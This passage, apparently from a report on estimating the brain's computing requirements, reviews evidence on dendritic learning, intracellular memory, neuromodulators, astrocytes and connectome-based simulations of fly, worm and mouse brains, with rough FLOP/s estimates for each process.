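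The evidence that real neurons learn this way is indirect. Von Hünerbein and colleagues cite Moore and colleagues' finding that dendrites spike several times as often as cell bodies, and experiments showing that inhibition near the cell body can silence the cell while leaving its dendrites active. These findings show that activity in the dendrites and the cell body can differ, but not that the difference is an error signal. Some of the models place the error itself in a particular dendrite, where an experimenter could in principle measure it.

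If the proposal is right, it weakens the case for a higher computing estimate. Von Hünerbein and colleagues point out that comparing a neuron to a deep network does not show that dendrites are necessary, because networks of point neurons can already do what deep networks do. They think dendrites are necessary for learning with only local information. A computer is not limited to local information. It can deliver the error directly to each weight, using about twice the computation of running the network, so it does not need to simulate the dendrites that do this in the brain.

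### Memories inside the cell

Some researchers doubt that all memories are stored in synapses. Small spines can disappear within days, though large ones may last for months or years, according to *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*. Some theories hold that a memory survives because it is spread over many synapses, while others hold that it is stored in molecules inside the cell. *A computational passage-of-time model of the cerebellar Purkinje cell in eyeblink conditioning* cites findings in sea slugs and in the mammalian hippocampus that long-term memory can persist without changes in synaptic strength.

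The most precise evidence comes from Purkinje cells, the large output neurons of the cerebellar cortex. If an animal repeatedly hears a tone and then, after a fixed delay, gets a puff of air in the eye, it learns to blink just before the puff. Purkinje cells normally fire continuously and inhibit the cells they contact. After training, certain Purkinje cells pause at the right moment, and the pause triggers the blink.

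*Flow of Time* describes the traditional explanation, in which other cells provide the timing. The tone sets off activity in a huge population of granule cells, with different cells active at different delays. A Purkinje cell only has to adjust its synapses to respond to the cells active at the right moment.

Johansson and colleagues tested this in 2014 by bypassing the granule cells. They replaced the tone with electrical stimulation of the fibres that run from the granule cells to the Purkinje cell, and also stimulated the fibre that normally signals the puff. *Encoding Temporal Features of Skilled Movements* reports that the cell still learned the interval and that its firing was lowest about 75 milliseconds before the expected signal. Blocking the nearby inhibitory cells did not disrupt the timing, but in later work, blocking mGluR7, a receptor that acts through chemical reactions inside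 the cell, disrupted it.

Changing the synapses' strength could change the depth of the pause, but would not obviously set its timing when the stimulation contained no clue to the interval. *Quantitative properties of the creation and activation of a cell-intrinsic duration-encoding engram* therefore treats the Purkinje cell as storing a number, the length of the interval. Nobody knows the mechanism, but *A biochemical mechanism for time-encoding memory formation within individual synapses* (Mandwal, Orlandi and colleagues, 2021) proposes one that operates separately in each synapse. The experiment shows that a Purkinje cell can time an interval by itself, but not that it usually does so in an intact brain. A table in *Cerebellar Time and Relative Time* lists both granule-cell timing and learned Purkinje-cell pauses, and the two could work together.

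Even if the memory is entirely chemical, it would add little computing. Humans have roughly 15 million Purkinje cells, and each receives about 200,000 of these fibres, for a total of about 3 × 10^12 synapses. If each synapse had its own timer, accurate to 10 milliseconds, and each update took ten operations, the total would be 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s. One timer per cell would take only 1.5 × 10^10 FLOP/s.

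A more radical proposal is that neurons store memories in RNA or in lasting changes to which genes they use. In 2018, David Glanzman's laboratory took RNA from sea slugs that had become more sensitive after electric shocks and injected it into untrained ones, which then also withdrew for longer when touched. Critics replied that the RNA might simply have made the animals more reactive, without carrying a specific memory. Heightened sensitivity is a very simple kind of learning, and nobody has transferred a specific association, such as a route through a maze, in a way that other laboratories can reliably repeat.

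In 2023, the cognitive scientist Samuel Gershman tried to combine the molecular and synaptic views. In his model, molecules in the cell store slowly changing knowledge of how the world works, while synapses store what the brain currently infers from it. The proposal still needs a mechanism for writing specific knowledge into molecules and reading it out again. RNA has enough capacity, since each of its units can hold two bits, and 24 strands of 1,000 units could hold as much as 10,000 synapses at 4.7 bits each. But storing information takes no arithmetic. Reading a gene also takes minutes, so such a store could influence fast thought only through the channels and synapses it helps to build.

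### Counting proteins as processors

In 2002, the philosopher Paul Thagard argued that if molecules compute, a count of the brain's processors should include its proteins. Carlsmith quotes him as multiplying a billion proteins per neuron by 100 billion neurons to get 10^17, but the product is 10^20. Thagard estimated a total of about 10^21 calculations per second, and correcting the error would raise it a thousandfold if the rest of his calculation stayed the same.

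The brain can use at most about 2 × 10^20 molecules of ATP per second, which is too few for that many chemical calculations because it allows only two molecules per second for each of 10^20 proteins. Proteins can change shape without using ATP, but resetting them reliably for the next calculation takes energy. Upinder Bhalla, who models chemical signalling in neurons, gave a much lower estimate in 2014 of about a million chemical computations per second per neuron, or 10^17 per second for 10^11 neurons.

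Carlsmith's test, whether a process changes the signals a cell sends, is also a reason not to treat every protein as a processor. Most proteins maintain the cell, and thousands of identical ones may together determine a single quantity, such as the strength of a synapse. A program that reproduces the cell's signals can leave out everything else. Branch-ELM, for example, replaces thousands of channel equations with 20 memory units.

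Some people take the argument further and infer that the cell's computation must be simple because so little information goes in and out. If a neuron has 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, each receiving one spike per second timed to the millisecond, it receives about 10,000 to 100,000 bits per second and sends about ten. Carlsmith does not think this settles the matter, because a small input can require an enormous amount of computing. His example is RSA-240, a number of about 800 bits that took some 900 years of processor time to factor, though neurons are surely not factoring large numbers.

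The argument can also fail if the modeller watches the cell for too short a time. The experiments in imitating pyramidal cells used simulations of six or ten seconds with fixed synapses. A chemical change that alters the cell's firing the next day would not affect such a test. For learning and memory, the signals the cell sends much later also matter, and they may depend on molecules that seem irrelevant at first.

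Molecular processes are also slow, which is another reason to expect them to add little computation. Signals that depend on diffusing chemicals usually take seconds, and changes in gene activity take minutes, so a simulation can update them infrequently. Tracking the activity of 20,000 genes in each of 10^11 neurons, with ten operations per gene once a minute, would add only about 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s, which is less than a simple integrate-and-fire model of every neuron requires.

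Slow changes can still depend on fast events. The spike-timing rule produces changes that may last for hours, but a program that simulates it has to track the order of spikes to within a few milliseconds. Eve Marder, who studies small circuits in crabs and lobsters, told Carlsmith that fast and slow processes in the nervous system constantly interact, and that the usual separation between them partly reflects what experimenters can measure and simulate. If the slow variables affect one another through fast reactions that nobody can summarise, the program may have to update them all at the faster rate.

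Slow processes can also require a lot of computation if there are enough of them. The structure on the receiving side of a synapse contains thousands of proteins. Tracking 1,000 chemical quantities at each of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and updating each quantity once per second with ten operations, would take 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP/s, well above Carlsmith's range. Tracking ten quantities per synapse would take 10^16 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Benna and Fusi's model needs only about ten to protect memories over a very wide range of timescales, but no experiment has yet established how many of a real synapse's chemical quantities vary independently and affect what it later transmits.

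## Neuromodulators, neuropeptides and glia: signals outside the wiring diagram

Neurons release chemicals that drift to cells they share no synapse with. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, respond to these chemicals and release some of their own. Neuron-count estimates leave out these signals because they assume that neurons influence one another only through spikes that arrive at synapses. Even a map of every neuron and synapse would not show them. *Beyond the connectome* (2012) calls such maps incomplete because the chemicals keep changing how excitable neurons are and how well their synapses work.

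### Fast transmission and modulation

A fast transmitter such as glutamate crosses a gap of about 20 nanometres, and its effect on the receiving cell's voltage usually fades within tens of milliseconds. Neuromodulators, such as dopamine, serotonin, noradrenaline and the neuropeptides (short chains of amino acids), spread farther and last longer. Research that Carlsmith cites suggests neuropeptides persist for minutes in the fluid between cells and reach targets hundreds of micrometres away. Most modulators bind to receptors that start a chain of chemical reactions inside the cell instead of opening an ion channel directly. Their effects begin slowly and last from hundreds of milliseconds to many minutes.

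Modulators also have a different kind of effect. A fast transmitter pushes the cell's voltage up or down, whereas a modulator typically changes how the cell responds to its other inputs. For a point neuron, this can be written as

y = g(a(c) × Σ_i w_i x_i − θ(c))

where c is the local concentration of the modulator, a(c) scales the cell's inputs, and θ(c) is its threshold. Suppose that the weighted sum is 5, a(c) is 1 and the threshold is 4, so the cell fires. If a modulator raises the threshold to 6, the same inputs through the same synapses leave the cell silent.

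Neurons release neuropeptides much less often than fast transmitters. Carlsmith cites an estimate that a nerve ending in the pituitary gland needs about 400 spikes to release one vesicle of peptide, and that a cell making the hormone oxytocin releases about one vesicle every few seconds. Each vesicle may contain more than ten times as many messenger molecules as an ordinary one, and the cell cannot recycle them.

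### One crab circuit, several rhythms

The best-studied example of modulation is the stomatogastric ganglion of the crab, a cluster of about 30 neurons that drives the stomach muscles. It produces two rhythms. The pyloric rhythm, which pumps and filters food, runs continuously at about one cycle per second. The slower gastric mill rhythm, which moves the teeth inside the stomach, runs intermittently.

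Three pacemaker cells start each pyloric cycle with a burst of spikes that silences the other cells in the circuit. When the burst ends, a cell called LP recovers first and fires its own burst, followed by a group of cells called PY. The order depends on the synapses, on how quickly each cell recovers from inhibition, and on modulators that neurons in neighbouring ganglia release into the circuit.

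Cutting one nerve removes these modulators but leaves the circuit's own synapses intact. Hamood, Haddad and colleagues (2015), in *Quantitative Reevaluation of the Effects of Short- and Long-Term Removal*, found that the pyloric rhythm slowed and the timing of its bursts shifted within 30 minutes. In some animals the rhythm stops, according to Schneider, Cronin and colleagues (2024), in *Convergent Comodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Circuit Output*. Adding a peptide to the fluid around the cells restores the rhythm, but its form depends on the peptide. Proctolin gives a rhythm similar to the normal one, while a peptide called CCAP makes the LP cell fire much faster.

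A modulator can change which rhythms a neuron fires with. In *Neuropeptide Modulation Enables Biphasic Internetwork Coordination via a Dual-Network Neuron*, a neuron called LPG fired only in time with the pyloric rhythm until the researchers added the peptide Gly1-SIFamide. The gastric mill rhythm, which had been silent, then started, and LPG fired in time with both rhythms.

These experiments support the objection to neuron counts. Cutting the nerve changes the circuit's behavior but not the number of neurons and synapses, so a model that contains only fixed weights and thresholds will be wrong most of the time. The experiments do not show that what such a model leaves out takes much computing. Schneider and colleagues used three peptides that open the same type of ion channel and differ mainly in which cells have receptors for them.

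### Twenty million circuits, one rhythm

If a change in one type of channel can alter the rhythm, one might expect the circuit to work only when all its channels and synapses have exactly the right strengths. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) tested this by simulating the pyloric circuit of the lobster, which is very similar to the crab's. They reduced it to three model cells (one for the pacemakers, one for LP and one for PY) joined by seven synapses. Each cell had eight types of membrane conductance, which represent its ion channels. They used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY. Four of the synapses had five possible strengths and the other three had six, so the number of different circuits was

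5 × 5 × 6 × 5^4 × 6^3 = 20,250,000

They simulated them all, and about 20 percent produced the three bursts in the right order. A stricter test required each of 15 measurements of the rhythm, such as the length of the cycle and of each burst, to fall within two standard deviations of the average for 99 real lobsters. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 percent of the total.

The successful circuits had little in common. They included every possible combination of the model cells. Six of the seven synapses ranged from absent to the maximum strength tested, and only the seventh, from LP to PY, had to be weak. Even among circuits whose rhythms matched to within 10 percent on all 15 measurements, most synapses still covered the whole range of strengths.

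This weakens the objection, because if very different channels and synapses produce the same rhythm, a modeller can build a working circuit without copying any one animal's exact values. Real animals seem to vary in the same way. Prinz and colleagues cite measurements in which the strength of a given current in the same identified cell differed severalfold between individuals. A more recent simulation study, *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, used simpler model cells and found that 7 of its 15 parameters spanned more than 94 percent of their allowed range.

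But 98% of the combinations failed the strict test, so the values do have to suit one another. The model cells were also fairly detailed, so the study cannot show that simple threshold units would be enough. All 20 million circuits take about the same number of operations per second to run, so the result reduces how much a modeller has to measure but has little effect on how much a computer has to calculate.

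Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, doubted whether a database of simulated circuits can settle how animals build real ones. Prinz and colleagues noted that a circuit has to work under many different modulators, which might rule out many of their solutions. In later simulations, however, circuits that also responded correctly to dopamine still differed widely in some of their properties. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* points out that disturbing two seemingly identical circuits can reveal differences, so a model that matches the normal rhythm may still fail when conditions change.

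One follow-up, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic*, generated 100 models of the pyloric circuit and found that the rhythm withstood changes to the synapses better than changes to the cells' own channels. This gives the critics some support, because neuron-count estimates are based mainly on synapses.

Modulators may also help keep the rhythm similar from one crab to another. Schneider and colleagues applied one, two or three peptides while keeping the total concentration the same. Mixtures reduced the differences between animals at a medium concentration, but not at very low or very high ones. This is probably because each peptide acts on a different set of cells, and a mixture evens out differences in how many receptors each animal has. The mixtures did not make isolated LP cells more alike, so the effect seems to come from the circuit as a whole.

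### The worm's wiring and its wireless signals

The stomach circuit is only a small part of a crab's nervous system. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, researchers have a wiring map that lets them compare wired and wireless signals across almost the entire nervous system.

Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023), in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, mapped where neuropeptides could carry signals. They combined laboratory tests of which peptides activate which receptors, data on which neurons express the peptide and receptor genes, and the positions of the neurons' fibres. They counted one neuron as linked to another if the first makes a peptide, the second has a matching receptor, and both have fibres in the same bundle.

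| Network | Share of possible links present | Approximate number of links |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical synapses | 2.5% | 2,300 |
| Neuropeptides, short range | 34% | 31,000 |

The peptide network is more than ten times as dense as the synaptic one. The two networks share 1,522 links, about two thirds of the synaptic links but only 5 percent of the peptide links. Up to 18 different peptide-receptor pairs connect the same two neurons. The peptide network also includes the two CAN cells, which have no chemical synapses but without which the worm dies.

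The researchers inferred these possible links from genes and binding tests, but did not observe any signals. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) observed signals directly in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*. They used light to activate neurons one at a time in 113 worms, while a calcium dye showed which other neurons responded within 30 seconds. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. By their strict statistical criteria, 1,310 pairs, or 6 percent, were functionally connected, including pairs whose signals passed through other neurons. If most of the 31,000 possible peptide links caused quick, strong responses, this figure should have been much higher, although the criteria probably missed many weak or unreliable connections.

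The researchers then tested how well the wiring predicts these responses. They built a simulation from the map of synapses, using gene expression to decide which synapses excite and which inhibit. Pairs with a large predicted response tended to have a larger measured one. Across all pairs, however, R² was below zero, so guessing the average response every time would have been more accurate. Adjusting the strengths and signs of the existing connections to fit the measurements improved the agreement, but it remained poor.

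To see how much of the mismatch came from wireless signals, Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18 mutant worms that cannot properly release vesicles carrying neuropeptides and modulators such as dopamine. These worms had fewer functional connections, and predictions from the wiring matched their responses somewhat better, though still badly. Wireless signals therefore explain part of the mismatch. The rest could come from wrong assumptions in the simulation, such as how fast each neuron responds, or from changes in the animal's state.

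The team found 53 pairs of neurons that were connected in normal worms but reliably unconnected in the mutants, so these pairs probably communicate only by wireless signals. They make up 4 percent of the functional connections, although Randi and colleagues think the true number is higher. Signals between these pairs were about as fast as the others, and some vesicle-dependent signals took less than a second. These speeds contradict the usual view that neuropeptides act only slowly.

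This result may not apply to larger brains, because a worm's head is tiny and the time a molecule takes to diffuse grows with the square of the distance. Travelling ten times as far takes a hundred times as long. Randi and colleagues mention this limitation. They also immobilised their worms, and the genetic changes needed for the experiment had made the worms much less active than normal.

### What astrocytes do at synapses

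The brain has about one glial cell for every neuron, and the cerebral cortex has about three, according to the research that Carlsmith reviews. Textbooks used to give a ratio of ten to one for the brain, which would make glia a large reserve of possible computing power, but better counting methods have lowered that figure. Many glia insulate axons or defend the brain against infection. Astrocytes, star-shaped cells that make up perhaps 20 to 40 percent of glia, or 17 to 34 billion cells, are the best candidates for a role in processing information.

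Astrocytes have fine branches that wrap around synapses, clear away used transmitter and control the level of potassium in the surrounding fluid. *Astrocytes, Noradrenaline, α1-Adrenoreceptors, and Neuromodulation* cites a finding that up to 90 percent of synapses in the mouse cortex have an astrocyte branch beside them. Carlsmith cites an estimate of about two million synapses per human astrocyte, but this cannot be the average for the whole brain. Astrocytes mostly occupy separate territories, and dividing even 10^15 synapses among 17 billion astrocytes gives only about 59,000 each.

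Astrocytes respond to transmitters and modulators with a rise in internal calcium rather than with spikes. The rise sometimes occurs in one small branch and sometimes throughout the cell, and the astrocyte may then release chemicals that act on neurons. Some calcium responses begin about a tenth of a second after the neurons become active, but many take seconds. In one zebrafish experiment that Carlsmith describes, astrocytes appeared to add up evidence that the fish's actions were having no effect, and then made the fish change its behaviour. This is a computation, but keeping a running total takes only a few operations per step.

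The clearest evidence in mammals concerns noradrenaline (norepinephrine). Neurons in a small region of the brainstem release it across most of the brain, particularly when something important happens. Neuroscientists long assumed that it changes synapses by acting on neurons. In *Norepinephrine Signals Through Astrocytes To Modulate Synapses*, Lefton, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in slices of mouse hippocampus by stimulating the fibres from CA3 to CA1 and measuring the response. Noradrenaline weakened the response because the fibre endings released transmitter less often.

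When the researchers used a protein to cut the astrocytes' calcium response to noradrenaline by 75 percent, the weakening was only 4.8 percent, compared with about 23 percent in control slices (calculated from the reported ratio of 21 percent). Two other methods of suppressing calcium in astrocytes gave similar results.

The most direct test was to delete the receptor for noradrenaline from one type of cell at a time:

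| Cells targeted | Share of those cells reached | Effect of noradrenaline on synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 88–89% | Unchanged |
| Astrocytes | 76% | Absent |

Deletion was probably incomplete in both cell types. The amount of intact receptor gene fell by only 46 percent in neurons that received the gene-deleting virus, compared with neurons that did not, and by only 37 percent in astrocytes. But the effect disappeared in the astrocyte experiment despite the smaller reduction, so incomplete deletion does not easily explain the difference.

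Lefton and colleagues also traced the steps between the astrocyte and the synapse. Noradrenaline raises calcium in the astrocyte, and ATP outside the cells breaks down into adenosine, which binds to the endings of the CA3 cells and makes them release less transmitter. The effect disappeared when the researchers blocked the adenosine receptor. It was also absent in mice that lack the enzyme for the last step in making adenosine, although adenosine still worked when the researchers added it. An accompanying study by Chen and colleagues found a similar pathway that helps zebrafish larvae switch between behavioural states. *Science* published both studies in 2025.

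*Volume transmission signalling via astrocytes*, an older review, describes earlier experiments with conflicting results. Researchers raised calcium in mouse astrocytes through an artificial receptor, or removed a protein that many of the cells' calcium signals need. Neither noticeably changed excitatory transmission in the hippocampus, though the reviewers thought the method of stimulation might matter. The newer study is more convincing for noradrenaline because it used the natural receptor and blocked it in several independent ways, but it tested only one type of synapse, in slices. Noradrenaline may have other effects through astrocytes elsewhere. *Emerging roles of astrocytes in hippocampal circuitry and behavior* describes a separate pathway in which noradrenaline makes astrocytes release lactate, which supports neurons while memories form.

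Whether the noradrenaline receptor is on a neuron or an astrocyte makes little difference to an estimate of computing power. A program that multiplies the release probability of nearby synapses by a factor that depends on noradrenaline works in either case. It needs extra operations only if the astrocyte does more than pass the signal on, for example by combining it with the activity of the synapses it touches.

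### A memory in the astrocytes

Kozachkov, Slotine and Krotov give astrocytes a much larger role in *Neuron-Astrocyte Associative Memory* (2023). Their theory builds on associative memories, networks that recall a whole stored pattern when given part of it. In John Hopfield's classic 1982 network, every connection joins two neurons, and N neurons can store about 0.14N random patterns. If each connection joined four neurons, the number of patterns the network could store would grow roughly as N³.

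A synapse joins two neurons, but an astrocyte touches many synapses. If calcium passes between its branches at two synapses, the astrocyte can link all four neurons. The number of memories stored per neuron could then rise as the network grows, instead of staying constant.

To reach this capacity, a network of 1,000 neurons would need on the order of 10^12 separately adjustable pathways inside its astrocytes, because N³ patterns of N bits contain N⁴ bits in total. If calcium passes mainly between neighbouring branches, there are far fewer pathways and the capacity shrinks accordingly. Nobody has yet shown that real astrocytes can adjust even a small number of such pathways to store a particular memory.

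### How many operations these signals add

If the human brain's peptide network were as dense as the worm's, each of its 10^11 neurons could signal to about a third of the others, making about 3 × 10^21 links. A program simulating these signals would only have to track how much of each chemical is present in each place, because a receptor responds to a molecule in the same way whichever cell released it. Dividing the brain into cubes 50 micrometres wide gives about 10^10 cubes, and each update calculates how much of a chemical enters, leaves and breaks down in each cube.

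The table uses this method with some deliberately generous assumptions. Its figure of 150 receptor types is roughly the number of peptide receptors in the worm's genome, which Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues describe as similar to the human number. A typical neuron has only some of them. Ten updates per second are enough for all but the fastest of these signals.

| Process | Quantities tracked | Updates per second | Operations per update | FLOP/s |
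|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of 100 modulators through 10^10 cubes | 10^12 | 10 | 10 | 10^14 |
| 150 receptor types on each of 10^11 neurons | 1.5 × 10^13 | 10 | 10 | 1.5 × 10^15 |
| 100 quantities in each of 3 × 10^10 astrocytes | 3 × 10^12 | 10 | 10 | 3 × 10^14 |
| One quantity wherever an astrocyte meets a synapse | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10 | 10 | 10^16 to 10^17 |

The first three rows total about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which is twice the top of the simplest synaptic estimate (10^13 to 10^15) but well within the 10^13 to 10^17 that Carlsmith allows for synaptic transmission. Updating once per second, which would be enough for most modulators, would reduce the total tenfold. The fourth row is much larger because it covers every synapse, and it reaches the top of Carlsmith's range. It applies only if astrocytes treat each synapse separately and their activity there affects the neurons.

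The memory theory could push the total higher. If an astrocyte touches 10,000 synapses and has an adjustable pathway between each pair, that makes 50 million pathways per astrocyte and 1.5 × 10^18 in the brain. Two operations per pathway, once a second, would take 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. This is the largest estimate for any signal discussed here, and it has the least evidence.

Carlsmith's best guess is that none of these signals would raise the total substantially. He reasons that if the average glial cell needed as much computing as the average neuron, the total would rise by less than a factor of two, and Konrad Kording also suggested a factor of two. The brain's energy use suggests that glia do less than that. By one estimate, a non-neuronal cell uses only 3 percent as much energy as a neuron. If glia did most of the brain's information processing, they would have to be far more energy-efficient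 than neurons, and it would be odd for the brain to use so much energy on neurons.

Two kinds of electrical signal also bypass chemical synapses. Gap junctions are channels that let current flow directly between two cells, and because it flows continuously, a program has to update them at every time step instead of only at every spike. With a hypothetical ten junctions per neuron, three operations per junction at each step and 1,000 steps per second, they would need 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s, more than the first three rows of the table combined. Gap junctions are thought to be much rarer than chemical synapses, and many experts consider them easy to model. The other signal is the electric field around active neurons. It usually shifts a neighbouring cell's voltage by less than half a millivolt, while a resting cell is about 15 millivolts below its firing threshold. In laboratory experiments such fields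 can affect when cells fire, but it is not known whether they matter in a healthy brain. The fields come from groups of cells and act on groups of cells, so a coarse model might be enough.

### Cheap to compute does not mean unimportant

Carlsmith separates whether a mechanism matters from whether it adds much to a compute budget that already covers ordinary signalling and learning. The crab's stomach rhythm slows down or stops without the current that the three peptides activate. Yet adding that current to the model cells of Prinz and colleagues, which have eight conductances each, would mean only a ninth conductance and perhaps an eighth more arithmetic. A model without the current would simulate the wrong behaviour, however fast the computer.

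The same is true of gap junctions in the worm. The worm backs away when something touches its head, and this response depends mainly on two of the 58 synapses that the touch-sensitive cells make, both of them gap junctions. A model that left them out because they are rare would need almost as much computing but would fail to reproduce the behaviour.

A process that takes little computing power to simulate can still be very hard to study. The worm simulation had enough computing power but lacked information about which peptides each cell releases and when, how far they travel, and what they do on arrival. Most of this is unknown for the human brain. These gaps support Allen and Greaves's argument about understanding the brain much more than they support Dettmers's argument about computing power.

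How much the gaps matter depends on what someone is trying to build. A copy of a particular brain would need the right receptors in the right cells, or something with the same effect. A task-sufficient model would need to change its behaviour with circumstances, as the crab does using modulators, but it could use a different mechanism.

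## What brain simulations with simplified neurons get right and wrong

If the processes inside neurons are essential to what a brain does, a simulation that leaves them out should fail. Since 2024, researchers have been able to test this in the fruit fly *Drosophila*, because they have a map of the neurons and synapses in its central brain.

### A fly brain made of point neurons

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the map into a network of 127,400 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. All the neurons have the same membrane properties and differ only in their connections. The strength of a connection is proportional to its number of synapses, and a prediction of which transmitter the sending cell releases decides whether it excites or inhibits. A cell's voltage v and its synaptic input g follow

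dv/dt = (g − (v − v_rest)) ÷ 20 ms, and dg/dt = −g ÷ 5 ms

Each arriving spike changes g by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse in the connection. A cell rests at −52 millivolts and fires when v reaches −45. By these equations, one synapse raises v by at most 0.04 millivolts, so about 160 must be active together to make a resting cell fire. The change of 0.275 millivolts per synapse is the model's only free parameter, and the other values come from earlier work on flies. At 13 operations per neuron per millisecond, the whole network needs about 2 × 10^9 FLOP/s, which a laptop can provide.

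Most of the tests concerned feeding. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the proboscis's first segment. When Shiu and colleagues made the model's sugar-sensing neurons fire at 100 spikes per second, MN9 fired in every run. After they shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in one run out of 100.

They then used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and watched whether the proboscis extended. The model had predicted extension for 11 types, and 10 of them caused it. It had predicted no extension for the other 95, but 4 of them caused it. The model was right about 95 percent of the types, but only 14 types caused extension, so predicting "no extension" every time would have been right about 87 percent. The more impressive result is that the model identified 10 of those 14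 types with only one false positive.

The model was right on 91 percent of the 164 predictions that the researchers could test, or 84 percent without this screen. Some of the correct predictions were surprising. Earlier work had suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to weak salt. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, though not enough to stop a fly from responding to strong sugar, and experiments confirmed both. In a separate circuit for grooming the antennae, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to the same cell, with 103 and 78 synapses. The model correctly predicted that only the first group would excite the cell strongly. Shiu and colleagues add that another team used the model to identify neurons that regulate walking.

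The model's failures had fairly clear likely causes. A neuron type called Phantom is inhibitory, yet activating it makes real flies extend the proboscis, probably because it silences another inhibitory neuron. In the model, all neurons are silent until stimulated, so Phantom has nothing to silence. Another type, Usnea, is necessary for feeding in real flies but not in the model. When the researchers blocked an enzyme that Usnea needs to make neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if Usnea were silent. The model has no neuropeptides or gap junctions, and the researchers do not trust its absolute firing rates. They do not attribute any particular error to dendrites, though they think that modeling each neuron's shape better might improve the predictions.

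Most of these predictions answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a neuron responds to water. This is much easier than predicting spikes to the millisecond, as the networks that imitate single pyramidal cells had to do. But yes-or-no answers are closer to what matters for behaviour, since a fly either feeds or does not.

### A visual system trained to detect motion

A wiring map does not show how quickly each neuron responds or how strong a single synapse is. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) set these values by training their model. It has 45,669 neurons of 64 types, joined by 1.5 million connections. Like many real neurons in the early visual system, the model neurons do not fire spikes. Almost all of them are single compartments.

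The researchers assumed that neurons of one type share a time constant and a resting voltage, and that synapses between the same two types are equally strong. This left only 734 unknown numbers. They trained the network by backpropagation to estimate the motion in film clips, without using recordings of neural activity. A small extra network converted the neurons' activity into an estimate of motion, but it could not detect motion by itself because it received their activity from only one instant.

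Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 such networks and compared the ten best with the results of 26 published studies. Biologists knew for 32 cell types whether they respond more strongly to increases or decreases in light. The networks' median prediction was right for all 32, and the best network was right for 30. The networks also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 cells are direction-selective, with T4 responding to bright edges and T5 to dark ones. In one clear error, the voltage of the simulated Tm4 cells rose in response to a flash of light when it should have fallen.

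Training contributed little to the perfect score for 32 cell types. Networks with the correct wiring but random values for the unknown numbers also predicted these preferences accurately. Training on the task did help with direction selectivity, which the untrained networks predicted poorly.

In real flies, one subtype of T4 cell responds to upward motion. Some of the 50 trained networks reproduced this, while others made the cell prefer downward motion or gave it no preference. The average errors of the three groups on the motion task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, a difference of about 1 percent. Only one group matches the fly, but an engineer who just needed to detect motion could use any of them. This is some evidence that a model can perform a task without copying the brain's mechanism.

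The researchers modeled each neuron as a single compartment, except for CT1, a giant cell that spans the whole optic lobe and whose parts are electrically almost separate. They gave CT1 one compartment for each of the model's 721 columns in each of two layers, or about 1,440 in total. Treating it as one unit would have undercounted it by a factor of more than a thousand, but its compartments make up only 3 percent of the model.

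### Why cortex may be harder

Lappalainen and colleagues justify modelling neurons as single compartments by noting that many neurons in the optic lobe are small. A layer 5 pyramidal cell, with its long apical dendrite and NMDA spikes, is a much worse candidate for this simplification. If cortical neurons resemble CT1 more than they resemble its neighbours, we can learn little about them from the fly models.

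The fly circuits are also unusually easy to isolate. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* reports that small, independent groups of neurons best explain the fly brain's activity, and that stimulating one group has little effect on the others. This conclusion comes from modelling the wiring, but if it is correct, a simulation can get feeding right while getting most of the rest of the brain wrong. Cortical neurons are active all the time and excite one another through many loops, so an error in one place has more ways to spread. Shiu and colleagues expect their model to do badly wherever inhibition is constantly active.

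Another difference is that the fly models don't learn. The visual model also relies on about 700 neurons of each type having the same properties. Two pyramidal cells of the same type may have learned quite different things, so their synapses cannot share one value. No one has a wiring map of a whole mammalian brain, either.

As part of their fly study, Lappalainen and colleagues built artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, then tried to predict the activity of the networks' units from the wiring and the task alone. The median correlation between predicted and true activity was 0.85 when 10 percent of the possible connections were present and 0.38 when 80 percent were, because a network with fewer connections has fewer ways to do the task. Cortex is also sparsely connected, so a wiring map should narrow down how cortex works more than the size of cortex suggests.

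### The worm lacks measurements, not computing power

A wiring map has helped much less with *C. elegans*, whose full range of behaviour researchers still cannot simulate.

Modellers of the worm lack data on the strength and sign of many synapses, the electrical properties of each cell, and the effects of neuropeptides. Computing power cannot be what limits them. Simulating the worm's 302 cells as integrate-and-fire neurons takes about 4 × 10^6 FLOP/s. Even at 10^13 FLOP/s per cell, the highest figure given earlier for a compartmental model, the total would be 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s, less than a hundredth of the speed of a large supercomputer.

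Some of these gaps are easier to fill for the fly because its brain is larger. Measuring or fitting one cell type in its visual system supplies values for hundreds of neurons. The worm's neurons fall into about 118 classes, most with only two or three members, so measuring one class usually covers very few neurons. Some modellers have also fitted worm models to recorded activity, but a good fit then depends less on the wiring.

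The tests on the two animals also differed. Randi and colleagues used the worm's wiring to predict the size of the response for every measured pair of neurons, and the predictions were poor. Shiu and colleagues mostly tested whether selected fly neurons respond, along pathways strong enough to drive a behaviour. The fly model might do much worse on the worm's test, particularly since it leaves out the same wireless signals.

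### A mouse cortex with ten million detailed neurons

A team led by the Allen Institute and the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo has instead simulated a whole mouse cortex in detail. According to the Allen Institute's *One of worlds most detailed virtual brain simulations*, the model has almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. The conference paper, cited in the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025), gives nine million neurons.

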